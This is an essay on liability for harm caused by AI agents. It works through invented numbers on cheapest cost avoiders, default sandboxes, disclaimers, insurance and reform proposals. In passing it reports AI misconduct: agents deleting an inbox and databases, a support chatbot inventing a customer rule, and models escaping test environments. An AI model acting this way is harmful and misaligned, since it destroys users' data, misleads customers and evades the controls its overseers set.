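In Shavell's example, only the injurer can prevent the accident. With an AI agent, both the developer and the user can help prevent harm, the developer by building in safeguards and the user by choosing what to connect the agent to. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) explains why this case is harder. If the developer never pays, users have good reason to be careful but the developer has little, and the reverse is true if the developer always pays. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the loss.

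In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi proposed placing losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", roughly whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Haykel argues in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) that for agents this is often the developer, which controls the design and the training data, while users usually lack expertise. In some cases it is the user. Crane, for example, could have removed PocketOS's powerful token from an unrelated file at a lower cost than Anthropic could have found it.

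Negligence law has a similar test, the Hand formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Someone who skips the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. If the precaution only makes an accident less likely, the court should compare B with the reduction in expected loss.

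### A sandbox as advice or as a default

Suppose an agent causes expected harm of $100 per user a year without a sandbox and $20 with one, and all of this harm falls on users. The developer can turn on a sandbox for everyone for $10 per user. If it only advises users to set one up, 20 per cent do, each spending $30 worth of time. These figures are invented, but the method works with any others.

The developer could prevent $80 of harm for $10, and a user could prevent the same harm for $30. Both are careless under the Hand formula, because each precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent. A jury could therefore blame either or both, but the developer is the cheapest cost avoider.

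The total cost to society, per user, is:

- With advice alone: 20% × ($30 + $20) + 80% × $100 = $90
- With a default sandbox: $10 + $20 = $30

The default is therefore $60 better for each user, or $60 million a year for a million users. But the developer compares its own costs. If it builds the default and pays for the remaining harm, it bears the full $30. If it only gives advice, its cost depends on the law:

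| Rule | Developer's cost per user with advice alone |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer blocks every claim | $0 |
| Users who ignored the advice cannot claim | 20% × $20 = $4 |
| The developer pays a share *s* of the harm to those users | $4 + $80*s* |
| The developer pays for all harm | $4 + $80 = $84 |

Under the disclaimer, the developer would not build the default even if it cost the developer only the $10. If the developer pays a share *s*, the default becomes cheaper for it than giving advice once $4 + $80*s* exceeds $30, that is, when *s* is above 32.5 per cent. A developer that expects to pay 30 per cent therefore gives advice, which costs it $28 and costs society $90.

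The Miami jury assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the fault, which happens to be just above this threshold. But in the 33 states that Haykel counts as having modified comparative fault, a user with the other 67 per cent recovers nothing. If juries there always divide fault this way when users ignore the advice, the developer's cost falls to $4. It would pay its 33 per cent only in the 12 states with pure comparative fault. Haykel expects developers to argue often that users deserve at least half the blame.

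Many losses, like Fowler's eggs, also never lead to a claim. If only half of all harm leads to a successful claim, the developer pays $2 + $40*s* with advice and $20 with the default, and the threshold rises to 45 per cent. If less than about 16 per cent of harm leads to a successful claim, even full liability for each claim is not enough to make the developer build the default.

A low liability cap has almost the same effect as a disclaimer. The expected harm of $100 might be a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100,000. With a cap of $120, as in Anthropic's terms for a consumer who pays $20 a month, the developer's expected cost of giving only advice is about 10 cents per user.

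### Negligence or strict liability

The $30 figure assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm that happens despite the sandbox. Under negligence, a developer that built the default would have taken reasonable care and would owe nothing for that harm, so the default would cost it only $10. If it gave only advice, users without a sandbox could claim for the harm that a default would have prevented, which averages $64 across all users. The developer would then build the default if it expected to pay for more than about 16 per cent of that preventable harm.

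A negligence rule can lead a developer to choose the safer design even when the developer bears a much smaller share of the blame than strict liability would require, provided that courts identify the right precaution. Identifying it is easy when the precaution is a sandbox that competitors already include, but much harder when it is a choice about how to train a model. Under strict liability, courts do not need to know which precaution the developer should have taken.

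Strict liability also affects how many people use the agent. Suppose someone would gain only $15 a year from it and does not know about the remaining $20 of expected harm. Under negligence, the developer could charge $12, which covers its $10 cost, and this person would buy the agent even though it costs society $30. Under strict liability, the developer would have to charge at least $30, and the person would not buy it.

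### If more users follow the advice

Better advice reduces the harm, but it also makes the developer less willing to build the default:

| Users who set up a sandbox | Cost to society of advice alone | Share *s* above which the developer builds the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 30% |
| 20% | $90 | 32.5% |
| 50% | $75 | 40% |
| 80% | $60 | 70% |
| 90% | $55 | Never |

At 90 per cent, a developer that pays for all harm spends $28 with advice and $30 with the default, so it chooses advice. Society would be $25 better off with the default, because with advice users also spend time setting up sandboxes, which costs $27 per user on average. The developer does not pay for that time. Compensation for accidents cannot correct this, since careful users who suffer no accident have nothing to claim for.

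Such high compliance is unlikely for advice on a documentation page, which hardly anyone reads. It is more plausible if the agent will not start until the user has set up a sandbox.

### Harm to strangers

Disclaimers don't bind strangers, so strangers' claims can change the developer's decision even if users can't claim. If a quarter of the harm falls on strangers and the developer has to compensate them in full, advice costs it $21 per user and the default costs it $15. It therefore builds the default for everyone, and users benefit from the strangers' right to sue. With these figures, the default costs the developer less than advice once strangers suffer more than about 16 per cent of the harm.

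The result depends heavily on whether the developer also has to pay the user's share of the damages. If each wrongdoer pays only its own share and juries put 60 per cent of the blame on users without a sandbox, strangers would have to suffer more than 62.5 per cent of the harm before the developer built a default sandbox. If the strangers' losses are purely financial and the economic loss rule blocks their claims, the incentive to build it disappears.

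Users also have less reason to take care when others suffer the harm. Setting up a sandbox costs a user $30 but saves them only $20 if three-quarters of the harm falls on strangers, so a selfish user who will never have to compensate anyone skips it. Legal liability gives a user with no savings little more reason to set one up, because they have little to lose.

### Informed buyers and reputation

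If buyers understood the risks perfectly, the developer would build the default even if it bore no liability. Without the default, a well-informed user would set up a sandbox and bear a total cost of $50. With the default, the user would bear only $20, and so would pay up to $30 more for the agent. The default costs the developer $10, so both would gain. Herbosch accepts this reasoning for people who choose to use an agent, but notes that a developer cannot fully inform them if it cannot fully predict its agent's behaviour. A buyer who thinks the risk is a tenth of its real size values the default at only $8 and will not pay $10 for it.

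Reputation can partly replace this knowledge, since buyers who cannot judge a sandbox may still have heard about a deleted database. But an accident may also damage the reputation of companies that did not cause it. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing for a stock market listing, warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could affect it. If every developer loses customers after an accident, the company responsible bears only part of that loss and has less reason to prevent such accidents.

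### Developers that cannot pay, and their insurers

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds its assets. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Imagine a start-up with assets of $1 million, whose agent has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a $50 million disaster. A default sandbox would cost $1 million a year and reduce the chance to 2 per cent, preventing $4 million of expected harm a year. Because the start-up can lose at most $1 million, the sandbox would reduce its own expected losses by only $80,000 a year, so it will not build the sandbox however strict its liability is.

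Compulsory insurance can solve this if the insurer charges less for safer products. In the example where the developer pays for all harm, an accurate premium would be $84 per user with advice and $20 with the default, before the insurer's own costs. The developer would save $64 in premiums by spending $10. If the insurer charged everyone the same, the developer would save nothing, and insurance would make its incentives worse.

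EconoFact reports that insurers lack the reliable records of AI losses needed to set such prices with confidence, and that they fear extremely large losses. Many existing cyber and general liability policies still cover some AI risks, but some insurers have tried to limit their exposure with exclusions. An exclusion can make a firm more careful because the firm bears the loss itself, but it doesn't help an injured third party if the firm can't pay.

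In *The new liability surface of AI agents*, the actuary Li writes that insurance for agents is hard to price because agents behave unpredictably and their records often contain too little detail to show what happened. He cites OpenClaw, an agent that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. Insurers could require better logs as a condition of cover, much as cyber insurers commonly require extra login checks. One start-up that insures agents, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has published a safety standard and has its clients audited against it.

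Even large developers may be unable to insure against the worst cases. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

### Cheaper ways to reduce liability

A developer facing liability may try to pay less without making its agent safer, for example by keeping the preview label. If a beta clause blocks every claim and removing the label would allow them all, removing it raises the developer's cost per user from $0 to $30, even if it builds the default. The developer will leave preview only if doing so earns at least $30 more per user, as it does for some products. Google kept the beta label on Gmail from 2004 to 2009 and removed it partly because large businesses did not want to depend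 on unfinished software. The European Union's time limit on test versions addresses the problem more directly.

A developer can also reduce its share of liability by writing more warnings. Suppose a developer expects to bear 35 per cent of the harm to users without a sandbox. Advising users to set one up would cost it $32, including its share of the harm, so it plans to provide a sandbox by default for $30. Its lawyers then suggest three more warnings, which persuade nobody to set up a sandbox but lead juries to put more blame on users. The developer's share of the harm falls to 30 per cent, and the cost of relying on advice falls to $28. The developer therefore drops the default sandbox, and the cost to society stays at $90 instead of falling to $30.

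Developers may also avoid looking for dangers. Suppose a $1 million test has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a fault, and repairing the fault would cost $5 million and prevent $40 million of harm. On average, society gains $2.5 million from the test. A developer that would pay for only a quarter of the harm loses an average of $500,000 by running it. If a record of the fault could also support punitive damages, the developer has even less reason to run the test.

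VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, apply this reasoning to public warnings. They call candour "good for safety but terrible for litigation", because a warning is evidence that the company foresaw the harm, and they expect company lawyers to demand less candour. They say the laboratories would probably argue in their defence that they discussed the dangers often and worked to reduce them.

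A developer that did not know of a danger can still be liable for it. Product liability law generally holds manufacturers to what reasonable testing would have revealed, and wilful blindness can count as knowledge. Developers therefore have the strongest incentive to avoid testing for unusual dangers that a claimant would struggle to show they should have looked for.

### When more liability does harm

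Users may become careless if the developer always pays. Suppose a sandbox is on by default, and turning it off saves a user $5 worth of inconvenience a year but adds $80 of expected harm. If the developer will compensate every loss, the user has no financial reason to leave it on. New York's rule about informed buyers of optional safety equipment avoids this problem by making users who knowingly decline a protection bear the resulting loss.

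Some of the best evidence that users take less care when manufacturers are liable comes from small aircraft. In 1994 Congress ended most product liability claims over such aircraft once they were 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that an aircraft's probability of an accident fell when it passed that age and its manufacturer was no longer liable. Pilots and owners also seemed to take more care. Pilots have licences and much control over accidents, so the effect may be smaller among people who use an agent to sort photographs. Those people have a reason to be careful even if they expect compensation, because no payment fully replaces a family's only pictures.

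Strict liability can also stop useful releases. Suppose an agent benefits society by $200 per user, mostly through benefits to people other than the user, and the developer earns $20 per user before paying for safety or accidents. Even with the default sandbox, the developer would lose $10 per user if it had to pay for all the remaining harm. Unless it could raise its price, it would cancel the release, and society would lose a net benefit of $170 per user. Herbosch similarly argues that when an agent improves a doctor's diagnosis, patients may gain much of the value, but the developer cannot easily charge them for it.

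*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that among American manufacturers, low and moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation, and very high costs with less. This fits the worked example, in which a moderate share of the loss is enough to produce a better design.

Liability can also affect companies further down a supply chain. In the early 1990s, lawsuits over jaw implants frightened suppliers of the plastics used in medical implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found a large fall in innovation in implants but no significant effect on innovation in the plastics. A developer that feared claims over its model might similarly refuse to supply hospitals or small firms, although it could monitor their use of the model far more easily than a plastics company could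 monitor implants.

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) doubted whether product liability is worth its cost for widely sold products. They argued that market pressure and regulation often make such products safe already, and estimated that legal costs are about as large as the payments victims receive. Their argument is weaker for AI agents, because buyers know less about them and no American regulator approves them before sale.

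### How developers have responded so far

Anthropic has told investors that agents could expose it to large claims. It warned that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" for what agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Anthropic gave deleted data and financial transactions as examples of actions that are hard to reverse. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that the company also expects claims for product liability, negligence and failure to warn.

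These statements are weak evidence that liability makes Anthropic spend more on safety. Companies selling shares must disclose their risks, and their lawyers have reason to list too many, because disclosure helps defend the companies against investors who later lose money. The statements do suggest that Anthropic does not regard its liability caps as complete protection.

Anthropic also reports in the filing that it delayed training its next main model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and help competitors. After four models escaped from test environments, it suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations. Almazora reports no suggestion that Anthropic did this to avoid creating evidence, but with fewer evaluations it learns less about what the models can do.

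Many of the known safety changes followed bad publicity rather than court judgments. Replit separated test databases from live ones, and Railway added its 48-hour delay to direct deletions. Haykel describes a 2021 case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested that a child touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a plug. Amazon quickly blocked similar answers after news organisations reported the incident. In 2025, Cursor's support chatbot invented a rule that customers could use only one device. Many customers cancelled, and the company issued refunds and promised to label AI-generated replies, which warns customers but does not fix the chatbot.

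Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to these changes, so they cannot show what reputation alone would achieve. The changes also came after the harm had happened or nearly happened. Tesla made its clearest change, dropping the name "Autopilot" from its marketing in California, after pressure from a regulator and while it was still contesting the Miami verdict.

### Proposals for dividing liability

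Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, wants courts to apply product liability to AI and to ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Her model is the American system for medicines and medical devices, in which a regulator reviews products and lawsuits can later reveal dangers the regulator missed. In the sandbox example, her approach would make the developer liable for leaving the sandbox off. Regulation would also help where harm is too spread out for anyone to sue.

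Herbosch proposes strict liability for highly complex systems, such as self-driving cars, because users cannot judge their risks. But he would not let deployers claim for harm caused by their own carelessness. If ignoring advice to set up a sandbox counted as carelessness, this exception would reduce the developer's cost in the example to $4, and the developer would not build a default sandbox. His proposal works better if a deployer counts as careless only after switching off a protection or ignoring a clear danger. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has raised a similar concern, asking whether an innocent user should be responsible when a tool does something unforeseen.

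Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concentrates on disasters too large for any developer to pay for. Weil proposes strict liability for the most dangerous AI development, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a release has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and the developer and its insurers could pay only $10 billion. The unpaid $90 billion represents an expected loss of $9 million. If the same fault has a one in ten chance of causing a small accident, a court could add $90 million in punitive damages to that case. The possibility of those damages would raise the developer's expected liability by the missing $9 million before any disaster happened.

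The arithmetic is sound, but a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. US law also normally reserves punitive damages for serious wrongdoing, as Tesla's victory in *Banner* showed, so Weil's plan would require changing that rule.

A smaller reform would make cases easier to prove. One of Haykel's suggestions is that courts presume the developer liable if the injured person shows that the agent departed from published reliability methods or the industry's best practice. The developer could avoid liability by proving that it had followed the standards or, if there were none, had maintained reasonable safeguards. If this raised the proportion of harm that leads to a successful claim from half to all, the share of blame needed to make the developer in the example build the default would fall from 45 to 32.5 per cent.

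California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would instead reward precautions with legal protection. Private organisations would certify developers after audits, giving them a defence against claims for injury or property damage. If certification required a default sandbox, a developer could obtain this protection for $10 per user plus the cost of the audit, but if only written advice were required, the developer would have no reason to build the sandbox. Haykel fears that the organisations would compete for clients by being lenient, and that audits would quickly become outdated.

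Haykel also considers funds that compensate people without requiring proof of fault. A user could recover lost money quickly, and a stranger would not need the developer's internal records. But if every developer paid the same fee per user, a developer would save nothing on the fee by sandboxing its agent by default. To reward such precautions, each company's fee would have to rise with the harm its agents caused.
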